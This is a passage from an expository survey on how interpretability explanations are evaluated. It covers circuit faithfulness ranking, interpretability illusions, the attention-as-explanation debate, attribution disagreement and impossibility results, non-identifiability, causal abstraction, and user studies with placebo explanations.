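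### Ranking circuits of the same size

Researchers use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits, so an unreliable score could make them discard the better one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They suspected that replacement itself causes a problem, because the parts an evaluator keeps still receive signals from the parts outside the circuit, and replacement makes those signals wrong. A circuit could then score well because it copes with the wrong signals rather than because it does what the model does. They call this context distortion.

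They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, so neither had the advantage of containing more of the network. Each circuit S received two scores:

F(S) = −(average KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and the circuit's),

Q(S) = share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the model.

The KL divergence is zero when the probabilities match exactly and grows as they differ. F came from 100 prompts and Q from another 100. Q always used resampling, with signals from three other prompts for each test prompt, while F was tried with resampling, averages and zeros. A pair of circuits counted as misranked if one had the higher F and the other the higher Q.

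They used four tasks with published circuits: supplying missing names, completing acronyms, filling in documentation for Python code, and Greater-Than, in which the model completes a year that must be later than an earlier one. In Greater-Than, Q counts any year that is late enough, even if it differs from the model's answer. They also used ten InterpBench models, whose circuits are known.

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues made circuits by editing each task's reference circuit instead of searching for them. They replaced between one part and three-quarters of the parts with others. The table gives the share of pairs of edited circuits that faithfulness ranked in the wrong order.

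| Task | F with resampling | F with averages | F with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing names | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Ten InterpBench models | 0.7–16.3% | 1.1–21.6% | 8.4–70.2% |

On Greater-Than with zeros, choosing between circuits by faithfulness did worse than choosing at random. In the misranked pairs, the chosen circuit's Q was on average 25.5 percentage points lower than the other circuit's.

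They then ran four automated methods 30 times on each task: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC (which removes connections one by one) and Edge-SP (which learns through training which connections to keep). On the four tasks with published circuits, when both scores used resampling, faithfulness misranked 13.2% of pairs from Edge-SP, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. On the InterpBench models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%. Two other faithfulness measures, based on differences in logits and in probabilities, did about as badly on the published tasks, misranking 16.4% and 17.6% of pairs overall.

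The last experiment tested whether context distortion was the cause. Geng and colleagues chose 100 misranked pairs in which Q differed by at least half a percentage point and F ranked the two circuits in the same order on both sets of prompts. They then restored some of the replaced signals to their values in the untouched model, without changing the circuits. For each pair, they tried up to 50 selections of signals on one set of prompts and checked the successful ones on the other. In 96 pairs, at least one selection led faithfulness to rank the circuit with the higher Q first on both sets. In 60 pairs, restoring the signals entering about 5% of the eligible parts was enough.

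This is good evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking. It is weaker evidence that they caused the mistakes, because Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. The original signals also give both circuits information they might not have computed themselves. Repeating the search on pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly would be a useful control. If restoring signals reversed those rankings just as easily, the 96 reversals would show that the rankings are fragile, not that restoring signals corrects them.

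### How far the result depends on the yardstick

Geng and colleagues call the circuit with the lower Q "behaviourally worse", but Q also tests circuits by replacing signals. There is no way to run a circuit alone and see how it behaves naturally. When F uses zeros and Q uses resampling, the two scores may disagree because, as Miller and colleagues argued, different replacements require the circuits to do different things. The 53.4% for Greater-Than therefore shows how much the choice of replacement matters, but it doesn't establish that resampling ranks the circuits correctly.

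The comparisons with resampling on both sides avoid this objection but face another, because Q counts matching answers while F compares whole sets of probabilities. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 52% and "John" 48%, circuit A gives them 95% and 5%, and circuit B gives them 49% and 51%. A does better on Q because its top answer is the same as the model's. But B does better on F because its probabilities are much closer to the model's, with a KL divergence of 0.002 against 0.77 for A. Many people would call B the better copy. Geng and colleagues recognise that such cases occur but still count them as misrankings.

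Most of the disagreements were also small. On the published tasks with resampling, the median difference in Q among misranked pairs from the automated methods was 0.67 percentage points. Each Q for missing names is based on 300 comparisons (100 prompts with three replacements each), so a difference of 0.67 points amounts to two answers. Another set of prompts could easily reverse it. Only 36 of the 5,316 pairs (0.7%) were misranked with a difference of at least five points. The share was about the same among the edited circuits (333 of 50,535).

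Q isn't arbitrary, though, since it fell from 99% to 48% on the missing-names task as Geng and colleagues replaced more of the published circuit, and the known circuits in the InterpBench models all scored above 97%. But they accept that a circuit can match the model's answers without being its mechanism, and several different circuits may match equally well. On the Python task, the published circuit agreed with the model only 34% of the time, and three of the four automated methods found circuits with higher average agreement.

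A cautious reading is that faithfulness scores computed with resampling are rarely far wrong by this measure, but a small difference in score is a poor reason to prefer one circuit over another. Researchers who replace activations with averages or zeros should check whether the circuits rank the same under a different replacement.

### Interpretability illusions

Even when a part clearly matters, its label can be wrong. Researchers, or AI agents working for them, often label a neuron by reading the sentences that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for neuron 221 in BERT's twelfth layer. The top sentences from a collection of 164,246 Quora questions seemed to share one pattern, but those from other collections suggested different ones. The researchers attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's internal activity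 and partly to each collection covering only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. The imaginary neuron for "doctor" or "male" had the same problem, because its training data contained only male doctors. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a label on several datasets.

Changing a signal is a stronger test than reading sentences, because it shows what the signal does. The second part of the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues uses such changes to test labels. Suppose a model adds numbers by carrying the 1. Adding 17 and 25 requires a carry, but adding 30 and 47 doesn't. If a researcher has found the carry signal, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search looks for such a signal by training a direction in the model's activity so that these swaps succeed. On Llama 3.1, the outputs matched the prediction 65%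 of the time at the best layer, so carrying the 1 is at most a partial description of what the model does. Across the benchmark, SAE features worked no better than ordinary neurons.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a successful swap can still be misleading. The swap may work by activating a dormant pathway, which can affect the output but normally doesn't. For example, in an invented network with three internal signals, signal a differs between "John" and "Mary", but nothing later in the network uses it. Signal b can affect the output but is zero for every ordinary sentence. The network actually uses signal c. The output is c + 2b, where 1 means "John" and −1 means "Mary".

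| Sentence | a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mary | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| John, with a + b taken from Mary | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

In the last row, the researcher has changed the sum a + b from 1 to −1 and left the difference a − b at 1, which forces b to −1. The output switches to "Mary", as if the researcher had found the signal for the name. But c hasn't changed, and the network doesn't normally use b to tell the names apart. A method that searches for directions where swaps succeed could easily choose the a + b direction.

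*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion, so a researcher who applied it strictly would reject good explanations. It attributes the illusions they found in practice to how they trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues don't entirely reject swaps along a direction, and they discuss what further evidence would show that a direction is faithful.

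In the invented network, recording b on ordinary sentences would be enough to rule it out as the way the network distinguishes John from Mary, because b is always zero on those sentences. Signals in real networks are rarely exactly zero, so an evaluator would have to decide how little variation counts as dormant.

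## Checking whether a different explanation fits equally well

In that invented network, one extra measurement separates the right signal from the wrong one. But often two incompatible explanations get the same score on every test anyone has run. A high score for one is then no reason to prefer it to the other, a problem called lack of identifiability.

### Income or postcode?

The applicant in the earlier example has a high income, a favoured postcode and long employment. "Approved because of high income" and "approved because of a favoured postcode" tie on all the earlier tests of her score. Either fact alone gives her a score of 0.8, and removing either one leaves her at 0.9. The formula treats the two facts alike, so any test that also treats them alike must give them equal results. If the law lets the bank consider income but not postcodes, the bank will naturally offer the income explanation,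 and the postcode explanation will score no higher on these tests.

It is tempting to ask which fact really caused the approval, but the answer depends on what "caused" means.

| Meaning of "caused" | Answer |
|---|---|
| Without this fact, the model would have refused her | Neither |
| This fact alone was enough for approval | Both |
| This fact's contribution to the score, measured by its Shapley value | Half each (0.3 and 0.3) |

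All three answers are correct. We already know the whole formula, so no further experiment on it could help us choose between them. A regulator would do better to ask whether the model ever approves people it would refuse if not for their postcode, because that question has only one correct answer, which is yes.

Looking inside the system sometimes shows that one explanation fits better than the other. If the bank's program checks income first and looks up the postcode only when income is low, it never reads our applicant's postcode, and it seems fair to say that her income caused the approval. A program that checked the postcode first would give every applicant the same score, so nobody could distinguish the two programs by their outputs alone. But if the program computes both facts and then combines them, both explanations still fit equally well.

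### The dispute over attention weights

In 2019, language researchers had a well-known argument about explanations that fit equally well. Many text classifiers at the time were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and compute an internal signal for each word. An attention layer averages these signals using weights that add up to 1, and people often presented the words with the largest weights as the reasons for the output.

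In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) kept the signals fixed and looked for other attention weights that would give the same output. One network scored a film review 0.01, meaning negative, and put a lot of weight on "waste" in "what a waste of time". Very different weights, with the emphasis on "was", also gave 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random typically moved the score by only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible, so highlighting either one is misleading.

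"Attention is not Explanation" reports that, for many texts in all its datasets, very different attention weights gave nearly the same prediction. The main exception was hospital records that the network classified as diabetic, probably because a few words in them reveal the diagnosis. The paper suggests that recurrent networks may cause the problem by mixing information between words, so that the signal at "was" may already contain information about "waste". In simpler networks that process each word separately, attention agreed much better with other measures of importance. The paper also concedes that one output may have several plausible explanations.

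In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding another one doesn't make it false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had picked new attention weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them.

They therefore trained copies that imitated the original network's predictions but put their attention weights on different words. This worked, but the copies' weights couldn't differ as much from the original ones as Jain and Wallace's had. Next they gave each set of weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. The table shows this simple network's F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases it finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.

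| Weights given to the simple network | Film reviews | Diabetes records |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| From the original network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| From a copy that attends to other words | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights pick out words that help with the task, and the copies' weights usually don't, though on a fourth dataset, about anaemia, both sets of weights did equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some of the earlier datasets were poor tests. On two sets of news articles, networks with equal weights for every word did almost as well as networks with learned attention, so changing the weights could hardly matter.

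However, useful weights aren't necessarily faithful. The copies are also different networks, so each set of weights could be faithful to the network that produced it. Jain and Wallace's experiment avoids this problem by changing the weights within one network, and it shows that the output often depends little on them. But it doesn't show that "waste" was unimportant. Removing our loan applicant's high income doesn't change her score either, although her income was enough for approval.

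The two sides end up fairly close. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their copies should worry anyone who treats attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a network. Jain and Wallace grant that, for some purposes, an explanation may only need to give sufficient reasons, not all of them.

### When attribution methods disagree

Practitioners run into the same problem when they apply several attribution methods to one prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy contributed to a loan denial and another in which it counted against the denial.

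Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' descriptions of disagreement into six measures. The simplest, for the k inputs that each method ranks highest, is

feature agreement = (inputs that appear in both top-k lists) / k.

Stricter measures of agreement between two explanations also require an input to have the same rank, the same sign, or both. One study compared six methods, including LIME, a method for estimating Shapley values called KernelSHAP, and plain gradients. On news articles, for most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 places held the same word. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked large regions almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between two gradient methods that scored single pixels was 0.001.

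They then showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The most common reasons for choosing one were the method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with intuition (32%), and the habit of using LIME or SHAP for tabular data (23%). None of these shows which explanation is faithful to the model, and matching intuition only makes an explanation plausible. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, 12 either used a personal rule of thumb or had no way to resolve them. The other two suggested measuring faithfulness, which would help only partly because faithfulness tests also give conflicting results.

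Two methods can rank the same facts differently without either being wrong. For our applicant, removing facts one at a time ranks employment first, while Shapley values rank it last. Nearly all the interviewees knew that the sizes of attributions aren't comparable between methods, but many still expected the rankings to match.

### An impossibility theorem

An attribution can also be correct by its own definition but useless for the question someone wants to answer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods with two properties:

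- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output for a set of baseline cases.
- Linearity: if the model just adds up separate contributions from its inputs, the attribution for each input depends only on that input's contribution.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, which uses Shapley values, have both properties. People often use these methods to find out what would happen if one input changed, for example whether an applicant would benefit from earning more.

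Suppose two new loan models use only income in dollars. The applicant earns $50,000, and the baseline is someone who earns $20,000. Between the incomes in the table, each model's score changes linearly with income.

| Model | $20,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Completeness requires the attribution for income to be 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 in both models. But earning a little more would raise the applicant's score in model A and lower it in model B, so she can't tell from the attribution which to expect.

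The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, on two conditions. The input in question must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must include cases outside the range of changes that the user cares about. The type of model must also be flexible enough to behave in one way inside that range and bend freely outside it, as neural networks can. Now suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to decide which of two behaviours the model has within the range. Let s₁ and s₂ be the chances of recognising each behaviour correctly that they can guarantee for every model of this type. Then

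s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the attribution guarantees better results than guessing.

This is a worst case over all possible models, and the networks people train in practice might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training networks on real tables and images. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing, both at finding whether to raise or lower an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

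The theorem covers only attribution methods that are both complete and linear, although *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* summarises it as ruling out any attribution method that meets intuitive requirements across broad classes of models. Plain gradients, which aren't complete, reliably show the effect of a small enough change. For linear models, most methods give the right answer.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then testing the model directly. For example, a bank can raise an applicant's income in steps and record each score. The same advice applies to Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on a clinical trial's survival results. Even a value of zero doesn't guarantee that, but recalculating the results without each requirement would test it. Attributions are also weak evidence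 because people can alter them without changing the model's predictions.

### Counting the circuits in a small network

Researchers who look inside a network have more evidence than its inputs and outputs, but they may still not have enough to settle on one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network can do this in several ways. For example, it might check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it might check separately for "only A" and "only B".

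Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways, one of which started with circuits. They ran each circuit as a separate network and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then listed every way to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activity, and found about 536 per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. They then swapped activity between inputs, as in the test for the carried 1, and confirmed 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

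Larger networks made the problem worse. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network on up to four logic tasks at once reduced these numbers but didn't solve the problem, and neither did preferring the simplest explanation.

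The counts are probably higher than the number of seriously different explanations. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little noise, so a wrong circuit has few chances to fail. Two circuits also count separately if they differ by one spare neuron. But the search for logic gates left out any gate spread over several neurons, so it also missed some explanations.

The problem also occurs beyond XOR. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Méloux and colleagues couldn't search the rest of that network, let alone a language model. They acknowledge that large models may be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

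### Matching any algorithm to any network

The swaps in that experiment test for causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the matching activity in the network. Researchers need a map between the network's activity and the algorithm's steps. Distributed alignment search, the method used to look for the carried 1, uses a linear map, but the definition allows any reversible map.

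Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the map, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as all pieces of text do.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
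- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the correct answers.

Roughly, a flexible enough map can recover the whole input from a layer's activity, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and set the layer's activity to whatever produces that output. The map itself is then computing the algorithm, so we learn almost nothing about the network from the match. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting.

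They also trained such maps on Pythia language models, using the task of supplying a missing name. Their algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. With a flexible map, the models' outputs after a swap matched the algorithm's predictions essentially 100% of the time, even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover those models, since it assumes correct answers. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their match rate roughly followed the model's progress on the task.

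The problem did show up in one control, where the match was poor on test sentences with names that weren't in the map's training data. An evaluator should therefore test a map on new names, and also on a network with random weights.

Limiting researchers to linear maps would block the trick, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite the helix that language models use to represent numbers as evidence that networks don't always do this. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. They admit that nobody has a principled way to make that trade-off, a problem researchers also had with probes.

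### Too little evidence or too many causes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* places these results in a broader account of four ways an explanation can fail. The examples here come from the loan model.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result depends on the sample or on chance | Ten other applicants would have given a different answer |
| Misspecification: even the best explanation allowed fits badly | The best rule with one factor is right for only 6 of 8 types of applicant |
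| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | Income and postcode tie for our applicant |
| Mismatch: the measurement doesn't match the claim | Someone can infer home ownership from the postcode, and reports that the model uses it |

Ordinary statistical methods deal with estimation error, and comparisons with random networks catch many mismatches. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem and identifies two sources of it.

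Different explanations can fit equally well for two reasons. The first is underspecification, where there is too little evidence to tell the candidate explanations apart. It mainly affects probes, SAEs and attributions, and the suggested remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, for example only simple probes. The second is overdetermination, where several causes are each enough to produce the output. It mainly affects methods that find circuits by removing parts of the network, and the remedy is to query the network more.

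The paper illustrates overdetermination with a tiny network that copies its input X into two signals, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. If a researcher tests circuits by setting every signal outside the circuit to 0, the circuits "A only", "B only" and "A and B" all give the right output for every input. Preferring smaller circuits makes things worse, because it rules out "A and B" and leaves a tie between the other two. The network treats A and B identically, so no general preference for simplicity can break that tie.

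Changing one signal at a time does settle it. In the table, X is 0.

| | Output when A is set to 1 | Output when B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit "A only" | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit "B only" | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit "A and B" | 1 | 1 |

In this case we knew which changes would separate the circuits. In a large network, backup parts may become active only in some contexts, and finding the right changes is an open problem.

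### Explanations as answers to chosen questions

The paper proposes treating every explanation as a surrogate that someone builds to answer a stated set of questions. A researcher specifies the questions and how much each one matters (μ), the kinds of explanation allowed (ℰ), and a measure of error (D). The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q from μ of D(the system's answer to q, e's answer to q).

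The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in ℰ has the lowest error. Suppose ℰ contains the rules "approved if income is high", "approved if the postcode is favoured" and "approved if either is true". If the only question is what the model decides for our applicant, all three have an error of 0. If the questions cover all eight types of applicant equally, the errors are 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so only the third rule remains. Adding more questions can never return a rejected explanation to an error of 0. When several explanations tie for the lowest error, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

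This is a pragmatic view, in which the best explanation depends on what people want to know. Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability are realists who think a network runs one particular algorithm and their job is to find it. Méloux and colleagues give an example from physics that favours pragmatism. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different basic terms but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

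A realist can argue that a trained network is a much easier case than the physical world, because researchers can read and change every number in it. Much of the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found might disappear under stricter tests, as it does in the network with signals A and B. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't reject realism, but it points out that realists also need evidence that singles out the algorithm they propose. The experiments on small networks show that standard criteria often don't provide that evidence.

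The pragmatic view also has a weakness, because whoever chooses the questions can determine which explanation scores best. If the bank asks only about applicants with high incomes, "approved if income is high" is a perfect explanation of its model. The paper acknowledges that its framework can't prevent this, and recommends only that researchers state their choices so that readers can object. That is enough for an attentive regulator, who would notice that the questions leave out everyone with a low income, but it helps much less when an applicant sees only the bank's one-sentence explanation.

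In practice, pragmatists and realists often need the same experiments. As long as home ownership and favoured postcodes coincide, the false rule about homeowners predicts every loan decision, so a pragmatist who cares only about current applicants has no reason to reject it. But a pragmatist who also wants correct predictions after the housing market changes has to find out whether the model uses home ownership or postcode, just as a realist would.

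## Testing whether the explanation helps people understand, decide or repair

An evaluator can run most of the tests described so far without showing the explanation to anyone. But a faithful explanation may be too hard to follow, or may not answer the reader's question. To find out, the evaluator has to give it to people who need it for a task, such as a loan officer judging an applicant or an engineer repairing a model.

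### Liking, trust, prediction and decisions

User studies measure at least four things, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

| Measure | What participants do | What could raise it without a faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Rate how clear or satisfying the explanation is | Fluent wording |
| Trust | Follow the model's advice, or say they would | Anything that makes the model look careful |
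| Forward simulation | Predict the model's output on new cases | Guessing what a sensible model would do |
| Better decisions | Do the real task, scored against the right answer | Copying an accurate model |

Forward simulation is the closest of the four to completeness as Gilpin and colleagues define it, because it tests whether the explanation lets people anticipate the model's behaviour. But it needs a comparison group of people who haven't read the explanation. Someone who knows nothing about the loan model would probably guess that it approves people with high incomes, and would be right about six of the eight types of applicant. Someone who had read "approved because of high income" and took it as the rule would get the same six right. An evaluator who tested only people who had read the explanation could therefore wrongly conclude that it had helped them.

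More trust is an improvement only when it is warranted, so a study of trust needs some cases in which the model is wrong. Evaluators can also observe trust in people's behavior instead of asking about it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then chose again. An evaluator can count how often people change their choice when the AI disagrees, and how often the change is a mistake.

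Some studies test only whether people can follow an explanation. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), participants read rules about what an alien likes to eat and judged whether a recommended meal fitted them. Extra lines and newly defined concepts slowed people down much more than repeated terms did. This finding is useful to anyone writing an explanation, but it can't show whether an explanation is true of a model, because the experimenters wrote the rules themselves rather than deriving them from one.

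### A control group with an empty explanation

Many studies compare people who get an explanation with people who get none. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, object that almost any coherent explanation might do better than none, because people like a system that talks to them. They propose adding a third group that gets an empty explanation, which sounds like a reason but contains no new information. For the loan model, it might be "approved because you met our criteria".

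Researchers call uninformative explanations placebic, by analogy with placebos in medicine. Langer and colleagues introduced the idea in 1978, when they found that people would accept uninformative excuses for small inconveniences. Eiband and colleagues (2019) applied it to AI with a prototype app that recommended food. According to a summary by Shymanski and colleagues, placebic explanations in that small study raised trust about as much as real ones.

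A study that doesn't reward persuasion, the danger Herman warned about, could work like this:

1. Before the study, choose a main score that has right answers, such as predictions of the model's output. Collect ratings as well, but don't use them to pick the winner.
2. Assign people at random to no explanation, an empty one or the real one. The gap between the last two groups shows what the content adds.
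3. Keep the length, layout and waiting time the same for everyone.
4. Include cases in which the model is wrong, so that people who always agree with it lose points.
5. Check whether people read the explanations.

Spillner and colleagues asked people to predict which university students would drop out, and hid an instruction to pick the wrong option inside one of the AI's explanations. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. Accuracy still rose from 65.5% on participants' first choices to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions, close to the AI's own 73%. Final choices made in under two seconds were correct 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. Many participants had apparently looked at the AI's answer without reading its explanation.

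The 87% probably overstates how often people ignore explanations. The hidden instruction came in the easiest case, where everyone's first choice already matched the AI's, so they had little reason to read the explanation. Across the experiment, people spent about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them. A better check would use cases where the AI disagrees with people's first choice.

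### Chess puzzles and pension ages

Shymanski and colleagues taught people two chess tactics, forks and pins. Participants tried up to ten practice puzzles, and after a wrong move an AI agent recommended the right one. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and the third saw an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". All three groups then tried up to five test puzzles without help.

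The score for a puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so someone who solved it in two moves and 32 seconds got 1/√64, or 0.125.

| Explanation | Average score in practice | Average score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Informative | 0.126 | 0.129 |

During practice, the group given empty explanations did better than the group given none, so an evaluator who stopped there would have concluded that empty explanations help. In the test that followed, the group given informative explanations did significantly better than the group given empty ones, but not significantly better than the group given none.

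None of this showed up in the ratings, where the three groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction with the practice or with the agent, or in how much they thought its explanations helped. Shymanski and colleagues had expected both kinds of explanation to satisfy people more than no explanation. They suspect that the explanations were annoying because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. If so, the blur may also have slowed people down during practice, when the groups should have differed only in what they read.

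The chess results are also fragile because Shymanski and colleagues excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts. They dropped attempts that people didn't finish, that took more than five minutes or that contained more than ten mistakes. Those are signs of doing badly, so excluding them could have hidden or created differences between the groups. The lack of a significant difference in satisfaction also doesn't show that the groups were equally satisfied.

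Their second study, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), fixed some of this. Its 189 participants tried to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. One group received empty explanations, which repeated that the correct age would pay the most in the long run. Another received informative ones, such as that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. In the test, choices were off by an average of 2.52 years in the informative group, 2.87 in the group without explanations and 3.05 in the empty group.

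The group given informative explanations again clearly beat the group given empty ones. Its lead over the group without explanations was significant in the bonuses people earned for accuracy but not in their errors. This time Shymanski and colleagues also tested for equality. Errors differed by no more than half a year between the group given empty explanations and the group given none. Satisfaction with the agent differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale between the groups given empty and informative explanations.

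People who did better in the test had given higher ratings to the practice section and to how helpful the explanations were, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.32. But this may only mean that people who find a task easy like everything about it more. How much people liked the agent had almost no relation to how well they did.

Both studies measured how well explanations teach people a task, which is a bit different from how well they explain a model. The researchers wrote the chess explanations themselves, and a chess program may well find a move by searching ahead, without using the concept of a fork. The sentence about the fork would teach people equally well whether or not the program used that concept.

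### How correct an explanation has to be

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested forward simulation more directly by making explanations wrong by known amounts. They showed 200 people line graphs that an AI had supposedly sorted into class A or class B. Each graph contained a peak (A) or a valley (B) at a random place, among random bumps of about the same size. A heatmap highlighted the part that had determined the class, but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so people had to work out the rule. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer on 20 more without feedback.

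Baer and colleagues used no real AI and chose each graph's class when they drew it, so they knew exactly what the right explanation was. They could then shift the highlighted region sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the part that mattered. Each participant saw explanations at one level of correctness.

| Correctness of the explanations | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) | People who named the right rule |
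|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, with no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The best estimate is a loss of 6.6 percentage points at 85%, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7, so they don't show that people fail to notice an error of 15%.

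The averages don't show how much people differed. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, while many of the others stayed close to guessing. When explanations were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. So worse explanations mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI well.

Of the 23 people who predicted accurately, only 12 described the right rule afterwards. Nine described a wrong one, such as an overall trend, and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to use the highlights without understanding what the AI was supposed to be doing, or they may have understood it but failed to put it into words. One written question can't separate these possibilities. Still, an evaluator who measures only forward simulation could credit people with an understanding they don't have.

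People were also poor judges of their own understanding. When the explanations were 55% correct, accuracy was barely above chance, yet 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when the explanations were fully correct. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the explanations were fully correct, and mostly not at all when they weren't.

Developers who slightly improve a method's score on a faithfulness test may not help any user, while a large error can make an explanation worthless. We don't know where real methods fall on this scale, because Baer and colleagues measured correctness as overlap with a known region, and nobody knows that region for a real model. Their study also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether the 70% explanations misled people or failed to help them.

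### From prediction to decisions

Researchers used to hope that success on simple tasks like these would carry over to real decisions. In an early experiment of this kind, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2017) varied the length of explanations of a house-price model and whether people could see how the model worked. Narayanan and colleagues report that people found the model harder to predict when the explanation was longer or the workings were hidden. This suggests that short, transparent explanations are better for helping people predict a model.

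Buçinca and colleagues (2020) then checked whether such proxy tasks lead to the same conclusions as real ones. According to Spillner and colleagues, neither results on proxy tasks nor people's ratings predicted results when people made actual decisions with the AI's help. Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked for this kind of check between their levels of evaluation. So a method that does best at forward simulation has to be tested again on actual decisions.

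The results for decisions are mostly disappointing. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from experiments on people working with AI. People with AI did better than people alone, but worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, and providing explanations didn't change this.

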